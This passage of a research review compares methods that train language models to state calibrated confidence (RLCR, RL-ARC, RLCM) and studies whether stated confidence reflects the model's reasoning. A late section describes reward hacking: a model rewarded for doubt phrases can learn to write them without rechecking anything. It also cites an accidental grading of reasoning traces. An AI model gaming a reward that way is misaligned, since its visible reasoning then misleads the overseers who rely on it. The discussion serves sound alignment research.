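RLCR carried over less well from mathematics. After training on Big-Math, Damani and colleagues tested their models on five datasets outside mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Correctness-only training | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Same, with log-loss classifier | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
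| Same, with squared-error classifier | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Same, with linear probe | 52.5% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Same, with one more line in the prompt | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Plain RLCR still beat correctness-only training by a wide margin, but it only matched the squared-error classifier on the Brier score, and both did worse than always stating 50%. The classifiers lost most of their ability to rank answers: both had an AUROC of 0.78 in mathematics but less than 0.60 on these questions.

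The training questions may explain some of the difference between the two RLCR runs. Two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions were missing useful paragraphs, so the model could learn to recognise when it lacked a fact. By contrast, a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it. On SimpleQA, which is difficult almost entirely because of missing facts, RLCR had an ECE of 0.34 after training on HotpotQA and 0.54 after training on Big-Math.

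The warm-up on step-by-step checks of solutions gave the best calibration, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the base model's. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were a maths problem. Damani and colleagues found this by reading its responses, after first suspecting that it had forgotten what it knew. They added a line to the prompt telling the model to avoid this mistake, and accuracy rose to 49.8%.

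Calibration got slightly worse with the new prompt, though, so some of the warm-up's advantage on unfamiliar questions may have come from the faulty answers, which could be easier to recognise as wrong than ordinary mistakes. When accuracy drops suddenly on new material, reading some responses first can help show whether the calibration reward is the cause.

### RL-ARC on the same kind of test

Lee and Lee trained on Big-Math too and tested on six other datasets, including four of the five that Damani and colleagues used. They also trained one model on HotpotQA. The table gives average ECE, with AUROC in brackets.

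| Model and training questions | Correctness only | Same, with classifier | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.24 (0.51) | 0.20 (0.54) | 0.16 (0.54) |
| Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | 0.48 (0.55) | 0.24 (0.57) | 0.22 (0.66) | 0.17 (0.69) |
| Llama-8B, Big-Math | 0.53 (0.52) | not tested | 0.28 (0.64) | 0.19 (0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.60 (0.50) | not tested | 0.20 (0.57) | 0.16 (0.57) |

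The extra penalty on confidence in the reasoning lowered ECE in all four settings, a more consistent gain than RL-ARC showed in mathematics. With Qwen3-8B, ECE was lower than RLCR's on all six datasets, including SimpleQA (4,326 questions), where it fell from 0.46 to 0.35. With Qwen2.5-7B, the one clear exception was StrategyQA, where ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.19, but that test had only 229 questions.

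But for Qwen2.5-7B, most of this gain comes from lower confidence overall. Its AUROC of 0.54 is close to guessing, and its Brier score of 0.26 is slightly worse than always stating 50%. When Lee and Lee shuffled this model's confidence values among its answers, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.20. Stating 50% every time would have given an ECE of about 0.15. The evidence for RL-ARC is stronger on Qwen3-8B, where it has a Brier score of 0.23 and a somewhat higher AUROC than RLCR.

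Their classifier, like those in the RLCR paper, did worse on unfamiliar questions. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.83 on mathematics but 0.57 on the unfamiliar questions. Two teams have now found this drop with different classifiers, so it is one of the better-supported findings about transfer.

On the four datasets that both papers used, RLCR's average ECE after Big-Math training of Qwen2.5-7B was nearly the same, at 0.23 in one paper and 0.24 in the other. Their overall averages were further apart, at 0.25 and 0.20 respectively, mostly because each paper also included different datasets. The paper with the higher overall average included CommonsenseQA, where low confidence raises ECE.

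Both papers also found that correctness-only training on HotpotQA could make a model worse at mathematics, and that a calibration reward limited the loss. In Lee and Lee's tests, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73% for the base model to 49% after correctness-only training, but only to 66% with RLCR and 72% with RL-ARC. Damani and colleagues saw a smaller drop on MATH-500, from 46.8% to 38.6% with correctness-only training and to 45.4% with RLCR. Neither paper explains the effect. After training on mathematics, RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training on unfamiliar questions with Qwen2.5-7B, but more accurate with the other two models.

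### RLCM, and a very different result for RLCR

Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on science (GPQA), logic (LogiQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Their comparison includes C²GSPG, a method that trains confidence computed from token probabilities. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Further training | Source of the confidence | GPQA | LogiQA | LiveCodeBench |
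|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probe | 0.263 (28.0%) | 0.336 (47.8%) | 0.182 (32.6%) |
| Correctness only | Probe | 0.054 (36.0%) | 0.154 (49.0%) | 0.130 (38.0%) |
| C²GSPG | Token probability | 0.471 (32.6%) | 0.315 (50.5%) | 0.499 (37.4%) |
| RLCR | Stated number | 0.517 (17.3%) | 0.404 (49.5%) | 0.218 (36.1%) |
| RLCM | Probe | 0.044 (37.1%) | 0.145 (49.7%) | 0.051 (38.9%) |

On GPQA and LogiQA, correctness-only training with a probe did almost as well as RLCM, so the margin reward can account for only the remaining difference in ECE, about 0.01. This is true even though RLCM appears to beat RLCR by a factor of more than ten on GPQA. RLCM's low ECE on LogiQA is also less impressive because it got 49.7% of the questions right, so always stating 50% would have given an ECE below 0.01. The margin reward's gain on LiveCodeBench is larger and more convincing.

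The correctness-only probe was trained on just 80 maths problems, and its good result is surprising after the failures of the probe in the RLCR paper. It was a small network instead of a linear classifier, and its roughly 10,000 training examples were answers forced at every 500 tokens of each trace, whereas the RLCR paper's probe was trained on finished responses. But the same method gave an ECE of 0.263 on GPQA when the researchers applied it to the model before reinforcement learning. So a probe can carry over well, but it is hard to predict when it will.

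RLCR's own figure is harder to explain, because all three teams measured its stated confidence on GPQA and got results ranging from 0.09 to 0.52.

| Who ran RLCR | Starting model | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR's developers | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 43.3% | 0.10 |
| RLCR's developers | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 41.5% | 0.16 |
| RL-ARC's developers | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 40% | 0.24 |
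| RL-ARC's developers | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 40% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC's developers | Qwen3-8B | Big-Math | 51% | 0.12 |
| RL-ARC's developers | Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Big-Math | 57% | 0.09 |
| RLCM's developers | Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Another maths collection | 17.3% | 0.517 |

The readout can't explain this spread, because every row uses the stated confidence. The readout does matter when comparing RLCR with RLCM, since only one of them uses a probe. The kind of training question also explains little, because switching between mathematics and HotpotQA changed ECE by at most 0.06.

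The results depended more on who ran the method. With the same starting model and training collection, RLCR's developers got 0.10 and RL-ARC's developers got 0.24. The second team used about twice as many problems and sampled 8 responses per question instead of 32, and results also vary by chance between runs. The 0.14 gap is larger than most improvements that papers in this field report over each other.

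The starting model matters too, as the three Big-Math rows from RL-ARC's developers show. But a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also gave the lowest ECE in the table, so RLCR doesn't necessarily fail with that kind of starting model.

The model in the last row got 17.3% of GPQA questions right, while random guessing among the four options would get about 25%. It is probably failing to give its answer in the expected form, much like the model that put stray numbers in the answer field. That would account for part of its calibration error. All of the ECE was overconfidence, so the average stated confidence was about 69%. If the model had stated the same confidence but answered as accurately as the correctness-only version, its ECE would still have been at least 0.33.

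The model may also have had too little training to lower its confidence. Wang, Zuo and colleagues sampled six responses per question and used a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) one-fifth as large as the other two teams used for mathematics.

A chart in the same paper shows RLCR with an average confidence of 0.23 and a median of 0.01, which the researchers describe as a collapse to low confidence. This conflicts with their results on all eight test sets, where RLCR's error came entirely from overconfidence, which implies an average confidence of at least 0.58 on each. The chart may come from traces that the researchers cut short, but they don't state which responses it covers.

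The 0.517 result is therefore weak evidence against RLCR as a method. It is stronger evidence that the recipe doesn't automatically work with a new starting model and new settings, which matters to anyone planning to use it.

### Forecasts of real events

All the questions so far had known answers before training began. A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. Developers can avoid the wait by training on past events, but only if the text the model learned from predates those events. Otherwise the model may remember the outcomes, and its calibration will look far better than it is.

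Forecasting is easier in one respect. If the question is whether a given bill will pass by June, the event is fixed and the model supplies only a probability, so it can't choose an answer that is sure to be wrong. The Brier score alone is then a safe reward, without the correctness term that keeps RLCR from collapsing.

Single outcomes are a noisy measure of a forecast, since even a well-calibrated 70% forecast looks bad three times in ten. This noise matters because GRPO usually divides advantages by the spread of the scores. Suppose two responses forecast 60% and 62% for an event that then happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.160 and 0.144. Another pair forecasts 5% and 95%, with penalties of about 0.90 and 0.00. After the division, both pairs get advantages of −1 and +1, so a trivial difference affects training as much as a large one. Without it, the advantages are about ±0.01 for the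 first pair and ±0.45 for the second. Damani and colleagues dropped this division for RLCR, following a 2025 paper by Turtel and colleagues on training models to predict future events.

The guessing game with five possible outcomes is the closest the RLCR experiments come to a forecasting test, and the model was well calibrated on it. But the game's random draws all came from the same simple kind of process. Elections and prices depend on causes that change, so a model that is well calibrated on last year's events may not be well calibrated on later ones.

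### Long answers and larger models

A long answer has no single outcome to score. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the whole text has only about a 36% chance of being error-free. A calibrated model could state 95% as its confidence in a typical claim or 36% as its confidence in the whole text. RLCR's reward would teach it to state 36%, which is of little use to a reader who wants to know which claim to check.

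Scoring claims separately requires judging whether each one is correct. Behavioral Calibration avoids this by combining the claims' confidences and scoring the result against one final answer, but that doesn't work for a biography, which has no final answer. The three papers compared here test short answers, multiple-choice questions and programs, so their ECE figures don't show how well calibrated a model would be on essays or reports.

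These results also can't establish how well calibrated current commercial models are. The trained models have seven or eight billion parameters, and results for RLCR varied a good deal even among those. For a commercial model, the most direct check is to collect a few hundred questions with known answers from the intended use and compute the Brier score of its stated confidence. Stating the model's average accuracy for every question is a harder baseline to beat than always stating 50%, and scores 0.16 if the model gets 80% right. If the model's own score isn't lower than this baseline, it may still have learned a sensible average, but its confidence on individual questions adds no useful information beyond that average.

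## Whether stated confidence reflects the reasoning

A model can learn how often it is right on a kind of question and state that figure every time, regardless of what it wrote while working out the answer. This possibility is the basis of the best argument for process shaping.

1. A stated confidence can match average accuracy without depending on the doubts in the trace.
2. A number like that can mislead a user about a particular answer.
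3. Developers therefore have to train the reasoning as well as the number.

### Whether the number depends on the trace

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether stated confidence reflects the reasoning. At four and eight billion parameters, it compares the ordinary Qwen3-VL vision-language model with VL-Calibration, a version that another team trained to state separate confidences in what it sees and in its reasoning. The training worked by the usual measures. For the smaller model, average ECE over ten datasets fell from 0.432 to 0.116, and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.76.

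The researchers then changed parts of the trace to see whether the confidence changed too. When they swapped the description of the image for a different one, the confidence stayed almost the same in about 40% of cases for the ordinary model and 82% to 90% for the calibrated one. Swapping the reasoning had more effect, leaving the confidence almost the same in 18% to 23% of cases for the ordinary model and 34% to 48% for the calibrated one. Part of the difference between the models may come from the measure, which averaged the changes in the calibrated model's two confidences, so a swap that affected only one of them counted half.

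They also looked at hesitations such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 57% of the calibrated model's traces. They cut each trace just before a hesitation and again at the end of the sentence containing it, kept the final answer the same, and measured the confidence at both points. Confidence did not tend to fall between the two. In one case, the ordinary model's trace contained six hesitations and ended in a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10. The calibrated model was more responsive, with its confidence moving by more than two points after 51% of hesitations, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model. Not every hesitation should lower confidence, though, since a successful check is a reason to be surer.

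Another test hid the whole trace from the model. The score is the model's average confidence with the trace minus its average without it, and Yang and colleagues interpret a score near zero as a sign that the model ignores its trace. The smaller model scored 0.043 before calibration training and −0.012 after it. However, a model that uses its trace well could also score zero. Suppose a model gets half its answers right. Without the trace, it states 50% confidence every time, and with the trace, it states 90% on the right answers and 10% on the wrong ones. The average is 50% either way. Any model that is calibrated both with and without its trace must score zero, because its average confidence equals its accuracy in both cases. The smaller model's positive score before training isn't a good sign either, since it means that the trace made an overconfident model more confident.

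The most informative test compares a model's confidence in a sound trace with its confidence in a copy that contains one error, both written by other models. The smaller model's confidence was 5.9 points higher for the sound version before calibration training and 5.3 points higher after it. For the larger model, the gaps were 8.4 and 6.5 points. These gaps are small, and training didn't widen them. But in two of the three kinds of pair, the error is in the description or the reasoning and doesn't change the final answer, so a model that can confirm the answer another way has little reason to lower its confidence.

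The higher AUROC shows that the calibrated model doesn't give every answer the same average confidence. But it may have learned to recognise hard questions, which it could do without using the trace. A better test would take several attempts at the same question, some right and some wrong, and check whether the model gives the right ones higher confidence.

Evidence from text-only models is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ADVICE*, which found that swapping the answer hardly changed the stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering a model's activations just before its answer had no detectable effect on its stated confidence, while altering them just after the answer had a substantial effect. The paper concludes that the stated confidence is based on an assessment of how well the answer fits the question, rather than on the probabilities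 that produced the answer. That assessment could still draw on a reasoning trace, because activations after the answer can depend on all the earlier text.

In reasoning models, the trace can strongly affect stated confidence, as Yoon and colleagues found when they removed alternatives and backtracking from a Qwen model's traces. Stated confidence therefore depends on the reasoning in some models but not in all, and a low ECE is not enough to tell whether it does in a given model.

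### When an accurate average misleads

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Three-quarters of its reasoning traces are free of contradictions, and 95% of those answers are right. The other quarter contain a contradiction that the model never resolves, and only 35% of those answers are right. A hospital that accepts every answer with at least 70% confidence would accept all the answers with contradictory reasoning, although most of them are wrong.

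A user who acts on the number can reasonably reply that it only has to be accurate, whatever produced it. If a bank sends low-confidence answers to a clerk, it makes no difference whether a stated 60% comes from recognising a hard type of question or from reviewing the trace. The hospital example doesn't refute this, because that model's number is accurate only on average. AUROC and the Brier score would both reveal the problem. For example, stating 95% and 35% for the two groups would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.09. If a number already separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the trace could, a user gains nothing on those questions by knowing where it came from.

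A confidence number that depends only on the question cannot help a system choose between several attempts at that question, because every attempt gets the same number. It may also be less reliable on unfamiliar questions, where what the model has learned about which questions are hard may no longer apply.

Users read the explanation as well as the stated confidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which confident wording raised people's trust even when the answer was wrong. Someone who reads "clearly" and "without doubt" throughout an explanation may give little weight to a stated confidence of 60% at the end.

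### Whether the reasoning itself has to change

The conclusion about training the reasoning doesn't follow from the first two claims. If a model's stated confidence didn't depend on its reasoning trace, a better trace could improve that confidence only by changing the answer. The developer would first need to make the confidence depend on the trace.

Training a model's stated confidence may make it reflect the model's reasoning, since the model that Jang and colleagues trained checked itself more when its confidence was low. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have another system, such as a classifier or a second language model, assess the reasoning trace.

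An even simpler approach is to count words. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) divides the number of hedges in a trace, such as "maybe", by the number of checking phrases plus one. A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 2, but with five checking phrases it would score 1. A higher ratio suggests that more of the model's doubts remain unresolved. A program builds separate phrase lists for each model from 90 traces, without information about which answers were right. The method then puts the ratio and the stated confidence on a comparable scale and combines them.

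The researchers tested this on seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average AUROC over all 21 combinations.

| Source of the confidence | Runs per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.745 |
| Ratio of hedges to checks | 1 | 0.751 |
| Stated number and trace length | 1 | 0.775 |
| Stated number and ratio (SELFDOUBT) | 1 | 0.790 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |

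Adding the ratio to the stated number raised AUROC in 16 of the 21 combinations, so the traces contained some information about errors that was missing from the stated numbers. SELFDOUBT's lead over the combination with trace length was small enough to be due to chance.

Traces without any hedges made up 25% of the total, and 96.1% of their answers were marked right, compared with about 80% overall. Pandey and colleagues checked the 54 apparent errors by hand and judged only eight to be clear mistakes by the model, which would raise the figure to 99.4%. But they didn't check the answers marked right, so their corrections could only raise the figure. The method also depends heavily on the model. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces had no hedges, compared with seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775, and three of those seven answers were marked wrong.

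These results support using the reasoning as evidence, and the models needed no further training for it. A developer has more reason to change the reasoning if the traces contain too little evidence of error, for example because the model never considers alternatives.

### Faithful confidence and how it differs from calibration

Stated confidence is faithful when it matches the model's internal certainty, but that certainty isn't always a good guide to how often the model is right. Stated confidence can therefore be faithful without being calibrated, or the reverse.

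Suppose a model gives the same wrong year for a battle in 20 out of 20 runs and states 98% confidence. If agreement among samples is a fair measure of its internal certainty, the statement is faithful, though a model that often does this is badly calibrated. Now suppose it gives the same year in only eight of 20 runs, states that year with complete certainty and is right by luck. That statement is unfaithful, even though it wouldn't mislead a user about the year.

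Improving calibration can therefore make a model less faithful, and *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods sometimes did. If training teaches the first model to state 30% for that battle, its stated confidence better reflects its chance of being right but no longer matches the agreement among its runs. The 30% is still clearly better for someone deciding whether to rely on the date.

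Liu and colleagues measure whether a model's wording, rather than a stated number, matches its internal confidence. They break a response into claims, have a judge model rate how decisive each one sounds, and use agreement with 20 other responses as the internal confidence. One of their examples is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If the two claims score 1.0 and 0.5 for decisiveness, and all of the other responses support the first while 90% support the second, the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.4. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap, or 0.8. The word "possibly" lowers the score because it conveys less confidence in the year than the 90% agreement supports.

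Across 16 models, ordinary requests to express uncertainty improved faithfulness only slightly. In the MetaFaith method, a language model writes prompts that encourage another model to reflect on its confidence and include its doubts in the answer. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

### Faithfulness in reasoning models

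Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied the same idea to each step of a reasoning trace. If $D$ is how decisive a step sounds and $C$ is the model's internal confidence in it, the step's faithfulness is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Suppose a step begins "It must be that" and has a decisiveness of 0.95, but the internal confidence is 0.60. Its faithfulness is 0.65.

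The hard part is measuring $C$, which the researchers did in three ways. The first is based on how strongly the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates. The second combines token probabilities with the model's activations and carries uncertainty forward from earlier steps. For the third, they restarted the model ten times from the text before a step and had a judge count how many continuations were consistent with that step.

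The study used seven models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, law, multi-step puzzles and very hard expert questions. The main results are for two reasoning models, whose average faithfulness ranged from about 0.65 to 0.79 depending on the dataset and the measure of internal confidence. These scores are hard to judge on their own. If internal confidence varied evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 and the wording of every step had a decisiveness of 0.7, the average score would be 0.9, even though the decisiveness never changed with the confidence.

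The team tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two ordinary models with versions of them fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Each cell in the next table gives the value before and after that training. The "token" measure uses only next-token probabilities, and the "combined" measure also uses activations.

| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | Internal confidence, token | Internal confidence, combined | Faithfulness, token | Faithfulness, combined |
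|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| Llama, science | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen, science | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.85 → 0.68 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

Faithfulness fell in every row because the models sounded much less sure, while their measured internal confidence mostly stayed high. This is the reverse of the usual worry that models hide their doubts. The ordinary Qwen model shows why faithfulness alone isn't enough. It scored 0.85 and 0.88 on the science questions because it was internally confident and sounded decisive, but many of its answers were probably wrong, since the two reasoning models in the main results got only 40% and 47% right.

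Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. Two other models were both built from Qwen3's eight-billion-parameter base model. On the expert questions, the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a faithfulness of 0.79 by the token measure, compared with 0.55 for Qwen's own reasoning version.

Gani and colleagues also tried two prompts from MetaFaith, including the kind that had helped ordinary models most consistently. Accuracy improved, but average faithfulness hardly changed on any of the three measures. Two of the researchers had worked on MetaFaith, so the prompts probably didn't fail because the team was unfamiliar with the method.

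### When measures of internal confidence disagree

QwQ-32B is one of the two main reasoning models. On the expert questions, its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.55, while its internal confidence was 0.61 by the token measure, 0.70 by agreement among continuations and 0.82 by the combined measure. Depending on the measure, then, the wording roughly matches the model's confidence or falls well short of it. Which of the two models is more faithful also depends on the measure. DeepSeek-R1's smaller version is more faithful by both measures that use token probabilities, and QwQ is slightly more faithful by agreement.

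The scale is partly arbitrary as well. The token measure has no natural maximum, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 5.6 becomes 0.70, but dividing by 10 would have made it 0.56 and changed the faithfulness score without any change in the model. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they don't depend on the scale. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token measure but only 0.10 with agreement among continuations.

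The disagreement between the measures undermines any precise claim about how unfaithful a model is, since nobody knows which measure, if any, captures its internal certainty. Choosing the one that best predicts right answers wouldn't solve this, because a model can be internally certain and wrong. The finding about prompts is the most secure, as it holds for all three measures. The finding about reasoning training is less secure because the researchers didn't use the agreement measure for that comparison, and both measures they did use draw on token probabilities. Welch and colleagues found that these probabilities can be high after reasoning simply because the trace has committed to an answer. The traces clearly became more hesitant, but it is uncertain whether the hesitation was unfaithful.

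This also helps reconcile the results with SELFDOUBT. Hedges can be more common in wrong traces than in right ones even if they don't match a particular measure of internal confidence. A developer can therefore use hedges to find errors without first deciding whether they are faithful.

### The risk in grading the reasoning

A developer might try to make a model's doubts more informative by rewarding them. The main objection is that the model may learn to write doubts that earn the reward without affecting its answer. Suppose a grader adds 0.1 points for the phrase "let me check". The model gets the bonus for writing the phrase whether or not it then recalculates, so the reward favours recalculating only if that makes the final answer right more often.

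Such training could also ruin a method like SELFDOUBT, because extra checking phrases would lower the ratio and make wrong answers look safer. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test how well their method works when style changes. A reward for the faithfulness score would have a similar weakness, since a model could score well by making every step sound about as sure as the model is on average.

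Reward pressure on visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the reasoning trace from automated graders during reinforcement learning, but it has sometimes failed to do so. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's account of one such lapse, in which graders saw the reasoning in some of the training for recent models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

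The objection doesn't rule out all process shaping, because a reward can depend on the reasoning without scoring its wording. RLCM's reward works this way, and it preserved the self-corrections that correctness-only training made rarer. Wang, Zuo and colleagues also found that RLCM left hedges such as "perhaps" and admissions of missing knowledge about as common as in the starting model. The drop in self-corrections under correctness-only training shows that doubts can become rarer even when no reward scores them, so a developer should count them before and after any reinforcement learning.

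But counting the doubts can't show whether they had any effect. A developer could test this by forcing the model to answer just before and just after each doubt, much as Gai and colleagues did to measure premature confidence. If the answers never change, even in traces that start out wrong, the doubts are probably only stylistic.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the item "Express uncertainty" is a guideline. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises that customisation and personalisation won't override principles above the guideline level, but it doesn't promise this for guidelines. A user's preferred style could therefore affect how readily a model expresses doubt.

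Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) asks Claude to be calibrated and to be open about its confidence and reasoning, which covers both calibration and something close to faithful confidence. The two can conflict when a model is internally certain of something it usually gets wrong, as with the date of the battle. A number that reflects the model's record then serves the user better than one that reflects its certainty.
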